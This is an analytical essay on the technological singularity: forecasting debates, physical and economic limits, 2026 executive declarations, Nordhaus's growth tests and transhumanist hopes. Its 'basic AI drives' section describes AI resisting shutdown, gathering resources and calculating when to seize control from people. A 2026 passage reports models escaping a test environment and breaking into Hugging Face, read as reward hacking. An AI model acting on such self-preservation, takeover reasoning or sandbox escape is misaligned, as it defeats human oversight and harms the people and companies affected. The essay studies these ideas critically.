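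Vinge had compared people facing superhuman minds to goldfish facing people. Hanson thought the comparison failed because goldfish cannot think abstractly at all, whereas people can. People also know a good deal already about how minds work, and they work in groups that manage systems too complex for any one member. Hanson therefore did not expect the future to become completely unforeseeable past some point, and wrote that "our vision just fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual". But he mainly argued that people could understand a new kind of mind once someone had explained it to them, which is easier than predicting what it will do.

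Damien Sullivan argued that people can act as universal computers, able to carry out any computation given enough time and memory. On this view, a superhuman mind would differ from a human one in speed rather than in what it could compute. The condition about time and memory is the weak point, since understanding that comes too late is useless for forecasting.

Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. Intuitively, he still favoured the strong claim of unknowability, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more moderate view increasingly plausible. He imagined a creature much like a human with extraordinarily good intuition. The part that made its decisions might be no deeper than a person, but a huge organisation of simpler processes would prepare those decisions out of sight. In the emails collected by Finney and colleagues, Sullivan pointed out that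 large companies already work this way, since a human chief executive bases decisions on more processing than any one person could do.

Bostrom separated three claims that Vinge had joined: progress becomes extremely fast, superintelligence appears, and the future becomes unpredictable. He accepted that the first two might be true but doubted that the third would follow. He proposed the "track hypothesis" instead. A superintelligence with advanced technology could make the world match its values, and its makers would choose those values. A forecaster could therefore list the values that influential people would probably hold at the time and work out which state of the world would best satisfy each of them. The future would settle into one of these states. If the makers valued only pleasure, for example, matter would end up arranged to produce the most pleasure.

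Bostrom recognized that people might be unable to work out what that arrangement was or imagine what it would feel like. His hypothesis also assumes that the makers succeed in giving the machine their values. In 1998 he thought only a serious mistake would prevent this, but in his later work he treats such a mistake as a central danger.

Mitchell Porter suggested a more systematic method. Forecasters would list every question on which scenarios differ, give each question its own axis, and examine every combination of answers. Ten yes-or-no questions would produce 1,024 scenarios, many of which nobody had considered. The method does not establish which scenarios are likely, and Porter joked at the end of the email discussion that he had found out what would really happen by listing the possibilities and flipping a coin.

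### Predicting the result without the moves

Yudkowsky took the opposite view in 1998, answering the question of what life would be like after the singularity with "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question. He argued that forecasters take their assumptions from evolution, everyday physics and the game theory of mortal creatures, and that none of these assumptions would still hold.

Ten years later, Yudkowsky (2008) suggested in *Belief in Intelligence* that an onlooker may be able to predict the result of a more intelligent mind's actions without being able to predict the actions themselves. A weak chess player who believes that Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, is better than an ordinary grandmaster would still guess the same next move for either of them. But the belief does help the player predict the result, a probable win for Kasparov.

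He also gives an everyday example. A visitor to a strange city gets a lift to the airport from a local friend. At each junction the visitor cannot tell which way the friend will turn, but can confidently predict that the car will reach the airport. The prediction would be the same if the friend lived in another part of the city and took a completely different route.

In another essay, Yudkowsky imagines estimating how likely Kasparov is to make each possible move in every chess position. A computer then plays by choosing moves at random with those probabilities. In any position, his forecast of the computer's next move is the same as his forecast of Kasparov's. Yet he would expect to beat the computer and lose to Kasparov. If the computer makes a move he thought unlikely, it is probably a blunder, whereas a surprising move by Kasparov probably has a purpose that Yudkowsky missed.

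A reader of *Belief in Intelligence* commented that this kind of knowledge is quite ordinary. If someone sets a thermostat to 20°C, anyone can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will switch on, which depends on the weather. But the prediction requires knowing the setting, and it fails if the heater is too weak or somebody opens all the windows.

The same conditions apply to a superintelligence. An onlooker must know what it is trying to achieve, and must have reason to think that it can succeed and that no equally capable opponent will stop it. The rules of chess define winning, but no rules fix the goals of a new kind of mind. A forecaster who is unsure of the goal has to consider each possibility:

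probability of an outcome = sum over all goals of (probability of the goal × probability of the outcome given that goal)

Suppose a machine has one of ten equally likely goals, and each goal leads to a different final state of the world. A forecaster can then give no final state a probability above 10%. But if nine of the ten goals require large amounts of energy, the forecaster can be about 90% confident that the machine will try to obtain energy. The forecaster can be even more confident of facts that hold under all ten goals, such as the laws of physics.

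### Physical limits

Nielsen argued in 1998 that people can find limits on future technology without knowing what that technology will be. Under Einstein's theory of relativity, for example, anyone who could send a signal faster than light could also send messages into the past, so physicists have good reason to think such signals impossible. Nielsen also noted that two groups of researchers showed in 1982 that no device can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. They used only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s, so existing theories may imply other limits that no one has noticed yet.

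Mathematics also sets limits. One of Nielsen's examples was Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of taking a short description of an enormous logic circuit and working out what the circuit will output. Computer scientists have proved that no ordinary computer can solve every case efficiently. A superintelligence could still solve small or easy cases, but its intelligence would not remove the general limit.

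Vinge recalled having claimed, perhaps through a character in one of his stories, that after the singularity any goal people could state and measure would be achievable. He agreed that Nielsen's examples showed that some clear goals would remain out of reach.

The speed of light supports a more specific prediction, that fast minds that need to work together closely should stay physically close, whatever they are working on. A signal that follows the Earth's surface to the opposite side and back travels about 40,000 kilometres, which takes at least 0.13 seconds. A person hardly notices that delay, but a mind thinking a million times faster would experience it as about 37 hours. The prediction is weaker if the minds can divide their work into parts that need little communication.

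Energy limits computation as well. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat:

E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10^−21 joules, so a one-kilowatt computer can erase at most about 3.5 × 10^23 bits a second. Existing chips are far from this limit. A computer that ran colder could erase more bits with the same energy, and one that avoided erasing information could in principle escape the limit, so the formula rules out some machines without setting an upper limit on thought.

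Bostrom used physics and a guess about motives to predict that a superintelligence would spread into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. At half the speed of light, it would need about 200,000 years to cross our galaxy, which is billions of years old. If this were the usual result of a singularity, an earlier civilisation should have reached us long ago, yet astronomers see no sign of one. Perhaps there was no earlier civilisation. Vinge had suggested that other civilisations might be too strange for people to interact with, but in 1998 he wrote that self-destruction would explain their absence better than the singularity does.

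Benford and More expected ordinary physical constraints to slow the singularity down. Benford thought that minds beyond the singularity would still depend on the rest of humanity for physical power, while Vinge expected them to build their own infrastructure soon. More argued that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people and companies, so it would often have to work at their pace. He predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity". Businesses, for example, had used computers for decades before productivity clearly rose. More's argument is plausible for a few machines that have to buy what they need, but less so if machines also run the factories.

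Nielsen admitted that such limits were perhaps not very interesting. Knowing that nobody will travel faster than light doesn't help predict what governments or families will be like, and he was unsure whether people could say much about social institutions.

### Goals that serve almost any end

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argues in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain tendencies unless their designers explicitly counteract them. These tendencies would make some of a machine's behaviour predictable even without knowing its final goal. The usual example is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It has a reason to protect both itself and its goal, because it would make fewer paperclips if someone destroyed it or gave it a new goal. It also has a reason to acquire metal and energy, which would allow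 it to make more.

Besides these three tendencies, Omohundro expects such systems to study and improve themselves, make their goals more precise, and use resources efficiently. Bostrom refined the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), arguing that some intermediate aims improve the chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. People with different goals also share intermediate aims. For example, someone who wants to build a hospital and someone who wants to start a war both need money.

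One prediction is that a superintelligence will avoid being switched off and gather energy and computing power, whether its goal is making paperclips or proving theorems. It would not need emotions or a fear of death to do this.

Some goals are exceptions. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI that aims to use as few resources as possible, and another that aims to be as unintelligent as possible. Such goals may be a tiny share of all possible goals, but developers do not choose goals at random, and they may deliberately build machines that accept being switched off. The share of possible goals that lead to a tendency is therefore poor evidence of how common that tendency will be among real machines.

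The prediction is strongest for goals that have no natural end, such as making as much of something as possible. A machine that only has to translate a document by noon gains almost nothing from owning a power station. The prediction also assumes that the machine pursues its goal consistently over time. Omohundro expects machines that improve themselves to become more consistent, but a machine without a lasting goal may have no reason to start improving itself.

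A machine that needs more resources to achieve its goal could trade for them or steal them, depending on how powerful it is. Suppose it has a 90% chance of achieving its goal if it cooperates with people. If it tries to seize control instead, it has a 50% chance of winning, and winning would raise its chance of achieving the goal to 99%. Seizing control therefore gives it just under a 50% chance overall, so it will cooperate. If its chance of winning were 95%, seizing control would give it about a 94% chance, so it would do that instead.

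### Competition and The Age of Em

If many agents compete, a forecaster can sometimes predict the overall result without knowing what each agent wants. Companies that cannot cover their costs go out of business, whatever their owners hoped. Likewise, minds that make many copies of themselves will outnumber those that don't. Bostrom accepted in 1998 that economic reasoning would apply to competing superintelligences, but suspected there might not be several independent ones.

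Sandberg thought competition was more likely. He wrote that one group could dominate the world through a new technology only if nobody else could stop or escape that technology. The group would also have to be far enough ahead to detect and prevent all rival projects, and be willing to risk desperate counterattacks. The United States had nuclear weapons first but could not stop other countries from developing them. Sandberg expected that superintelligence would also emerge from a field with many prototypes and competing groups. His comparison is weaker if an intelligence explosion is possible, because a short lead could then become a very large one.

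Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) is the most detailed attempt to forecast a world of this kind. An em, short for emulation, is an upload, a computer copy of a particular person's mind. Hanson assumes that ems become possible before other machines reach human-level intelligence, and that many organisations compete to use them. He then applies standard economics and social science to work out what follows.

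His central prediction is that the typical em will earn little more than it needs to exist. Suppose an em's work earns $5 an hour and the computer that runs it costs $1 an hour. Anyone with a spare computer can make $4 an hour by running another copy. As copies multiply, each one's work earns less, until a new copy earns barely more than it costs to run. If computers are scarce, their rent rises instead, and the owners of the hardware collect the difference.

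Hanson expects most ems to be copies of fewer than about a thousand people, because employers would choose the most productive minds and copy them many times. A typical em would think about a thousand times faster than a human. Ems would live in a few very dense cities, partly because communication delays seem longer to faster minds. The em economy would double every month or so, roughly the rate his earlier work on growth modes had suggested for the next era.

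The method can give such specific answers because ems are psychologically human, so Hanson can use evidence on how people work, form groups and respond to incentives. For the same reason, *The Age of Em* avoids the hardest part of Vinge's challenge, which is to forecast minds that are better in kind. Ems mostly have only what Vinge calls weak superhumanity. Hanson thinks the em era might last only a year or two by the calendar, and he says little about what would come next.

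The assumption that ems come first also looks weaker than it did in 2016, because machine learning has advanced a long way while nobody has emulated a human brain. Hanson's argument about wages may still hold, since people can copy other software as easily as ems, but his forecasts of em families, religion and working habits depend on ems having human psychology. Governments could also make the wage forecast wrong by limiting copying or taxing the owners of computers.

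### The record of dated forecasts

Forecasts of when superhuman or human-level machines will arrive are easier to check than forecasts of life afterwards.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not, within the twentieth century | Wrong |
| Moravec, 1988 | Supercomputers powerful enough for human-level AI by 2010 | Right about the hardware by his own estimate, but human-level AI had not followed by that date |
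| Moravec, late 1990s | Robots as intelligent as humans by 2040 | Still open |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence, with surprise if it came before 2005 or after 2030 | Right that it would not come before 2005; the later limit is still open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI in 2029 | Still open, and dependent on the definition of "human-level" |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The singularity in 2045 | Still open |

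Moravec's first forecast was correct about hardware but still misleading. He estimated that a computer would need about ten trillion operations a second to match the brain, and Japan's Earth Simulator passed that speed in 2002. But the hardware trend was a poor guide to when anyone would know how to build a mind with such a computer.

Alexander Chislenko, another of the 1998 commentators, suspected that forecasters pay most attention to whatever is growing fastest, often just before it slows down. Forecasters had extrapolated population first, then energy use, then space travel and finally computing. Vinge agreed that this happens, but thought computing deserved special attention because powerful computers could plausibly lead to superhuman minds.

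Vinge also made a forecast about methods that has held up well. He wrote in 1998 that if engineers could not manage the complexity of large programs, better hardware might bring only small gains and the singularity might never come. He thought the singularity would be more likely if they turned to less predictable methods modelled on biology. People might then describe the most powerful systems in biological terms within ten or fifteen years. Developers began to succeed with one such method, training large artificial neural networks, in the early 2010s. The forecast was about how superhuman machines might be built, so its success does not test his claims about what happens after they arrive.

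Recent forecasters have made the opposite mistake from Good's. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and experienced forecasters, reported in 2026 that results on recent benchmarks suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, so forecasters know what they are predicting and can check the answer within months or years. The experts had recent data and were predicting systems that human engineers would build, so a prediction horizon can't explain their errors. Forecasts about a world after the singularity have to allow for such ordinary errors, as well as any caused by the arrival of greater-than-human minds.

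## How would anyone know that the singularity had begun?

To know that the singularity had begun, people would need a definition that specified something to measure. Most of those who announced the singularity in 2026 did not give one. Several leaders of technology companies said that year that it had begun or was close, but they meant different things by it, and each had a business that stood to gain if others believed them.

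### The declarations of 2026

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and an AI company, said in January that "we have entered the singularity" (Kahn 2026, *Welcome to the singularity*). His post of 22 July, which appears in Shivam's *AI singularity explained*, is a single sentence with a link and has no definition or measurement, so nobody could show it to be false.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was more careful in May. He said humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity" and described the progress of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own and that Google sells, as a dress rehearsal. This is a forecast, and many years without dramatic change would not disprove it.

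Sam Altman said "We're now, like, in the singularity" on a podcast released on 25 July. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) takes him to mean that AI can now improve itself, but the remarks it quotes include no evidence of this. In an essay the year before, he described only a "larval" form of recursive self-improvement. Days before the podcast, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman had an obvious interest in presenting the same technology as "hugely positive".

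Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payment company Stripe, told investors in August that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January. Patrick had already called 29 April "day 119 of the singularity" when he opened a conference that day, according to The Blaze's *This company just bet billions on the singularity happening this year* (2026). The brothers conceded that the word was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". The Free Press Journal's *Stripe Tells Investors The Singularity Began On January 1* explains that they meant a turning point in long-term trends, including a sharp rise in new companies. Their definition requires neither a superhuman mind nor a machine that improves itself.

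Stripe's figures for 2026, compared with a year earlier, do show a change:

- Revenue in the first half of the year was 41% higher.
- The number of companies founded through Atlas, Stripe's incorporation service, more than doubled.
- New sign-ups rose by 50%, the largest jump in Stripe's history.
- The median business that joined in 2026 earned 50% more than the 2025 group had at the same stage.

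But Stripe's customers are not a representative sample of the economy. *Stripe says "the singularity" has begun* (Primack and Lawler, 2026) reports that 88% of the fifty AI companies on a Forbes list use Stripe's products, and that the share of Stripe's revenue from AI and cryptocurrency companies more than doubled in a year. A boom in AI start-ups could produce much of this growth even if other industries did not grow at all. Payments through Stripe had also grown by 34% in 2025, before the supposed starting date.

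Census data point to a smaller change. Kahn cites an analysis by the Nasdaq Economic Institute, which found 20% more one-person firms since 2025 but hardly any increase in the formation of larger ones. Somebody who leaves a job and does the same work through a one-person firm raises that count without raising output. The Collisons also used the claim with investors, giving the unpredictable times ahead as a reason to keep Stripe private. Their letter accompanied Stripe's purchase of OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different AI models, for a reported $8 billion or more.

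### Jack Clark's lecture

In a lecture on 17 October at the International Monetary Fund's annual meeting in Bangkok, Jack Clark of Anthropic made the fullest case that the singularity had begun. The text, published in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), describes the singularity as a time when AI speeds up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up. Clark quoted Vinge's 1993 definition and said that the evidence of 2026 had convinced him that the singularity had begun.

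Clark gave examples from several fields. Anthropic's researchers produced almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. Biologists had used AI to design viruses from scratch and to find possible new drugs. AI systems could increasingly operate laboratory equipment remotely, and they had proposed solutions to famous problems in mathematics.

The mathematical results are the strongest part of this evidence. In July an AI model from Anthropic helped produce a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about systems of polynomial equations that had been open for decades. The counterexample is a set of formulas that other people can check by calculation, and Shivam reports that they did. In October OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model, on more than 370 open problems. Kahn writes that mathematicians may need months or years to work through them. According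 to The Next Web, OpenAI warned that results without computer-checked proofs could contain errors.

Even if most of the proofs hold up, they would not necessarily show that other fields are speeding up. Mathematics should speed up first because it needs no laboratories, patients or raw materials, and computers can check many of its results. A drug still has to go through years of trials.

Clark's definition concerns science as a whole, but his evidence consists of separate achievements. He also expects the general speed-up "in the coming years", so that part of his claim is a forecast. A better test would start from the long decline in research productivity, which he mentions himself. If AI has reversed this decline, each doubling of chip density should need less research spending, including spending on AI, than the one before. None of his examples measures this.

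Clark said openly that he both described AI's progress and helped cause it. Anthropic filed its prospectus nine days after the lecture.

### What the doubters objected to

Business Insider asked several researchers about Altman's claim, and most rejected it. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, doubted that even Altman believed it, because Altman had recently said that AI might do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. Yampolskiy said, "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." Both objections are strong if the singularity means Good's runaway, but they don't apply to the Collisons' claim, which was only that business trends had changed.

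The scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined "singularity". In remarks quoted by The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, he adds that people can still switch the systems off, and that employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI have quietly rehired them. The ability to switch the systems off counts against a loss of human control, but it is little evidence for or against acceleration, since people could also switch off a technology that was improving very fast.

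Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up", although he had said in March that AI had in effect already reached general human-level intelligence. The two statements are compatible, because human-level AI would not necessarily set off runaway progress. Huang also has a commercial interest in both, since Nvidia gains when customers believe that AI is very capable and could lose if fear of runaway progress led governments to restrict chip sales.

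James Barrat, who writes about the dangers of AI, agreed with Altman, but because he thought the break-in at Hugging Face showed that AI had "slipped from our control". Sean Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University saw the break-in as reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score by means its makers did not intend. On his reading, OpenAI failed to contain its models, but they had not chosen a new goal and were still trying to maximise the test score they had been given.

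Bostrom thought that current systems showed the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but lacked continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training. He also compared the singularity to crossing a black hole's event horizon, when "everything still seems the same as before". If the comparison holds, whether daily life feels ordinary or dizzying is no evidence of whether the singularity has begun. But a traveller who knew the black hole's mass and the distance to its centre could calculate the moment of crossing, and with the right measurements something similar might be possible for an economy.

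### Nordhaus's economic tests

The economist William Nordhaus proposed such measurements in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He set out the theory and his results in an earlier draft, Nordhaus (2017). He uses "singularity" to mean that improvements in information technology make the growth of the whole economy rise without limit.

Cheaper computing alone would not start a singularity, because people also need food, energy and buildings. The effect depends on how easily information technology can replace other things. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio of two quantities when their relative price changes by 1%. If information services halve in price compared with everything else and the elasticity is 2, people buy four times as much of them relative to other things, so relative spending on them doubles. If the elasticity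 is 0.5, people buy only 41% more, and relative spending falls by 29%.

On the demand side, an elasticity above 1 moves spending towards the sectors that improve fastest, so overall growth rises towards their rate. Nordhaus examined 89 categories of American consumption from 1929 to 2012. The categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which slowed growth by roughly 0.1% a year. A higher elasticity would have raised growth, but not above the rate of the fastest-improving sectors, so it could not have produced a singularity.

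The supply side has no such ceiling. Nordhaus uses a standard equation:

growth of output = α × (growth of capital + improvement of capital) + (1 − α) × growth of labour

Here α is the percentage by which output rises when capital increases by 1%. In a competitive economy it equals capital's share of income. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1, α climbs towards 1 as capital improves. The economy then consists of machines producing more and better machines, and a shortage of workers no longer holds back growth.

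Suppose 20% of output goes into new capital, and each dollar of capital yields 30 cents of output a year. Without wear and tear, capital grows by 6% a year. If technology improves capital by 10% a year, each dollar yields twice as much after about seven years. Capital then grows by 12% a year, and by 24% after another seven years.

Nordhaus ran a simulation with the same 10% improvement, a constant number of workers and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth rose sharply after about 70 years. Wages also rose enormously, but almost all income went to the owners of capital. Output in this model grows as a double exponential, like Kurzweil's computing curve. The model gives no date at which output becomes infinite, so Nordhaus counts the singularity as having arrived when the economy grows by more than 20% a year.

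He then applied six tests to American data, most of which ended between 2012 and 2015.

| Test | Sign of an approaching singularity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Ambiguous; it was close to 1 |
| Productivity | Growth that keeps rising | Negative; growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 |
| Capital's share of income | A rise towards 100% | Positive; up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
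| Capital compared with output | A ratio that rises faster and faster | Negative; the ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 |
| Information capital's share of all capital | A rise towards 100% | Positive, but slow |
| Gains missing from the statistics | Faster productivity growth in industries that use information technology | Negative |

In the simulation, growth passed 20% a year when capital's share of income passed 80%. If the American share kept rising at its recent pace, it would reach that level around 2100, give or take twenty years. Information capital would need more than a century to dominate. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. In the introduction to the published article, reprinted in the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), he calls this conclusion tentative but expects the tests to give early warning.

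Drawing a straight line to 2100 is a poor way to predict a process whose main feature is acceleration. A commenter on the forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* also objected that Nordhaus used a small amount of fairly short-term data and a model with strong assumptions. *Failed Singularity Model*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, accepts that the evidence contradicts Nordhaus's model but notes that many other models are possible.

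*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which machines generate data as they work, the data make them more productive, and higher output pays for more machines. Data or machines alone could produce only finite growth, but together they make output infinite at a finite date. Labour and capital need not be easy substitutes at the start, because better machines gradually make them so. An elasticity of substitution below 1 today would therefore not rule out a singularity later, which makes Nordhaus's first test less decisive than he thought.

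### The tests with newer figures

The productivity result has become less clear. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, saw a "productivity revival" in the figures for 2025. He also found that many businesses still used AI in minimal ways, while a small group automated whole processes. If the 1.0% growth that Nordhaus measured for 2000–14 doubled, it would be close to the 1.9% that Gordon found for 1920 to 1970. That would be a recovery, but the test for a singularity requires growth to pass its old peak and keep rising for years.

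Investment has moved faster. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, 77% more than the year before. That equals about 2.4% of American output, although some of the spending is abroad. Spending on this scale should raise the share of information capital, and perhaps the ratio of capital to output, even if the data centres never pay for themselves. Both tests could therefore give a false alarm during an investment boom.

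Capital's share of income could mislead too. Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026) treats a fall in labour's share as the surest sign that companies are adopting AI agents. But Nordhaus mentions evidence that much of the earlier rise in capital's share came from housing and measurement errors, which are unrelated to intelligent machines.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows several indicators at once, with fixed rules for how strongly each one suggests a takeoff. The laboratory warns that even if all of them pointed to a takeoff, they would not prove that explosive growth was coming.

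*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, by Anthropic's own economists (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), describes a modest, a substantial and an extreme path to 2030. On the modest path, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. In the extreme scenario that Clark presented at the IMF, American output rises from $30.77 trillion to about $44 trillion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026). That averages about 9% growth a year over four years, which would be extraordinary for a rich country but is less than half of Nordhaus's threshold.

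### Vinge's symptoms

Vinge's 1993 paper listed symptoms that people should notice as the singularity approached. Machines would take over increasingly high-level jobs, and ideas would spread faster and faster, so that even radical ones would soon become commonplace.

There is good evidence that machines have moved to higher-level tasks. They now write software and prove theorems, which few people can do well. The effect on jobs is less certain. ABC News reports thousands of recent job cuts that employers attributed to AI, but companies may also blame AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway.

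Nordhaus explains why the last step in automating a job matters most. When an airline needs one pilot per aircraft instead of two, each pilot's productivity doubles. When it needs none, the number of pilots no longer limits the number of flights. He also describes a race between automation and the invention of new tasks, as when computers created work for programmers. People would lose if machines learned new tasks faster than people could invent them. By this measure, one would have to count both the tasks that had been automated and the new tasks that still needed people.

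The spread of ideas is harder to measure. Shivam cites release dates compiled by Forbes, according to which Anthropic took 444 days to get from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4, then 186 days to reach its next leading model and 73 to reach the one after that. These intervals show how often a company releases products, and version numbers are partly a marketing decision. OpenAI's mathematics papers suggest that ideas can appear faster without spreading faster, since people still have to read them. The idea of the singularity took more than forty years to get from Vinge's magazine column to an IMF lecture.

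### Different definitions, different answers

The Collisons use "singularity" to mean a turning point in business trends. In that sense, it has probably begun for AI companies and for people who start small firms with AI tools. Several more years of census data would show whether the rise in new firms lasts and whether those firms survive.

There is good evidence that change is accelerating within AI. Shivam reports that, by METR's measure, the length of task an AI agent can complete at least half the time rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to roughly twelve hours by early 2026, doubling about every three months. Kurzweil's definition also requires an irreversible change in human life, which people could confirm only after enough time had passed. In Clark's sense, mathematics and programming may already qualify, but nobody has shown that science as a whole has sped up. Nordhaus's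 singularity has not arrived, since American growth is far below 20% a year in all recent figures.

It is still unclear whether an intelligence explosion has begun, because estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research are too rough. Defining the singularity as an intelligence explosion has the advantage that evidence could appear inside AI companies well before it showed up in national statistics. Outsiders would then depend on what the companies chose to publish.

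The prediction horizon is the hardest to observe. Forecasters who fail may simply have used a bad model, and those who succeed may not yet have reached the horizon.

Vinge's essential condition for the singularity was a mind greater than human. No system had clearly met it by late 2026, and there may never be an obvious date when one does. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, quoted in The Week, argue that there is "no single ladder" that both people and machines are climbing. AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. If that continues, machines will overtake people at different tasks in different years. Observers could then agree on every test result and still disagree about when a greater-than-human mind appeared.

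## Why do some expect the singularity to end disease, death and want?

People who expect this see disease, ageing and poverty as problems that humans have not been intelligent enough to solve, and they believe that superhuman minds could solve them. The hope of ending these problems is much older than the computer, but its early versions relied on education, medicine and engineering. Superhuman intelligence became the main proposed remedy only in the 1990s.

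### From Condorcet to the Extropians

In *Nicolas de Condorcet and the First Intelligence Explosion Hypothesis*, Prasad (2019) credits the French mathematician and revolutionary with two predictions that Kurzweil later made independently. Condorcet's *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind*, published posthumously in 1795, predicted that human life would keep getting longer and that people would keep improving their mental faculties.

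The mathematical part of Prasad's case is Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose n people judge independently whether a statement is true, and each is right with probability p. If p is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than a single member, and its chance of being right approaches 1 as n grows. With p at 0.6, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98%. Condorcet saw a feedback loop in which better collective decisions would improve schooling, which raises p, and medicine, which raises n. He therefore wanted education and the vote for everyone.

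This loop differs from Good's in that it raises the chance of answering a question correctly once somebody has asked it, and that chance can never exceed 1. The theorem doesn't explain where new ideas come from. It also works in reverse, so if p is 0.4, a majority of 101 is right only about 2% of the time.

Condorcet promised a lifespan whose limit nobody could name, though not immortality. Thomas Malthus, who wrote his 1798 essay on population partly in reply, objected that a limit may exist even if nobody can name it. He noted that breeders in Leicestershire were producing sheep with smaller and smaller heads, and that although no one could say where this would stop, the heads would never shrink to nothing. Average lifespans have more than doubled since then, so Condorcet was right that they would grow, but Malthus's objection still applies to anyone who extends the trend.

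Nikolai Fedorov, a Moscow librarian and devout Orthodox Christian who died in 1903, thought humanity had a common duty to defeat death and to use science to resurrect everyone who had ever lived. He thought people would have to settle other worlds to make room for the resurrected. He gave no date for any of this.

In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), the physicist J. D. Bernal proposed using engineering to prolong life. He imagined people living in hollow globes in space. After 60 to 120 years in an ordinary body, a person would exchange it for a machine that kept the brain alive and could connect it to other brains. Bernal expected some people to refuse, and thought those who accepted might leave the Earth to them.

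Max More's Extropian Principles, which first appeared in 1990, included an indefinite lifespan and greater intelligence among their goals for individuals. More wanted people to overcome biological and psychological limits by their own choice. These goals were not forecasts and did not depend on a singularity, which More doubted.

### From "as fast as possible" to the 2030s

Yudkowsky was 17 when he published "Staring into the Singularity" on the web in November 1996, and he revised it until 2001. The essay lists disease, old age, hunger, dictatorship and 150,000 deaths a day worldwide, all of which he called unnecessary. He argued that no problem is hard in itself, only "hard to a certain level of intelligence". Announcing the essay in *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) gave its "Interim Meaning of Life" as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

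In the same announcement, Yudkowsky called discussing life after the singularity futile. He was therefore promising an end to death in a world he thought nobody could describe. The two claims are compatible only if people know what the greater minds will want, just as a passenger who knows the driver is going to the airport can predict arriving there without knowing the route.

Kurzweil offered a schedule. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, predicted that biological and machine intelligence would merge and that people would become immortal by living as software. In *The Singularity Is Near* he expected microscopic robots to repair the body from inside the bloodstream during the 2020s, but his 2024 sequel puts them in the 2030s. He also told interviewers in 2024 that medicine would reach "longevity escape velocity" in the early 2030s. This is the point at which medical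 progress adds at least a year to a person's remaining life expectancy every year:

yearly change in remaining life expectancy = years gained from medical progress − 1

Average life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 years in the twentieth century, a gain of about 0.35 years per year. Reaching escape velocity would require nearly three times that pace, and the gains would have to go to people who are already old.

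The most detailed recent version comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. His October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, describes AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs as millions of copies and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He expects biologists to make 50 to 100 years' worth of progress within five to ten years of its arrival, which he thought could come as early as 2026. Arena Magazine's *Life Liberty and Superintelligence* ranks the essay among the most sophisticated and concrete accounts of AI going well.

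Sam Altman makes broader and vaguer promises, without naming any disease that will disappear or any lifespan that people will reach. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) expects intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He argues that, with good governance, people could then in theory have anything else. He suggests that by 2035 they might have started to colonise space or connected their brains directly to computers. He expects each wonder to become routine before the next arrives, so that the singularity "happens bit by bit".

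Altman writes that "intelligence too cheap to meter" is well within reach. Lewis Strauss, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, made the same promise about electricity in 1954. Nuclear fuel turned out to be cheap, but the power stations and wires were still expensive.

### The argument they share

None of these writers sets the argument out in full, but the recent versions have the same structure:

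1. Suffering comes from features of bodies and surroundings that people could change.
2. Enough intelligence can find out how to change them.
3. People would endorse the result.
4. The fastest way to relieve suffering is therefore to create greater intelligence.

The first premise has strong support in the case of disease. Smallpox killed people throughout recorded history until vaccination eradicated it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who shares Kurzweil's ethics but not his technological optimism, points out in *The Singularity Is Far* that people have been overcoming nature with technology for at least 10,000 years. The premise is weaker for suffering that comes from how people treat one another.

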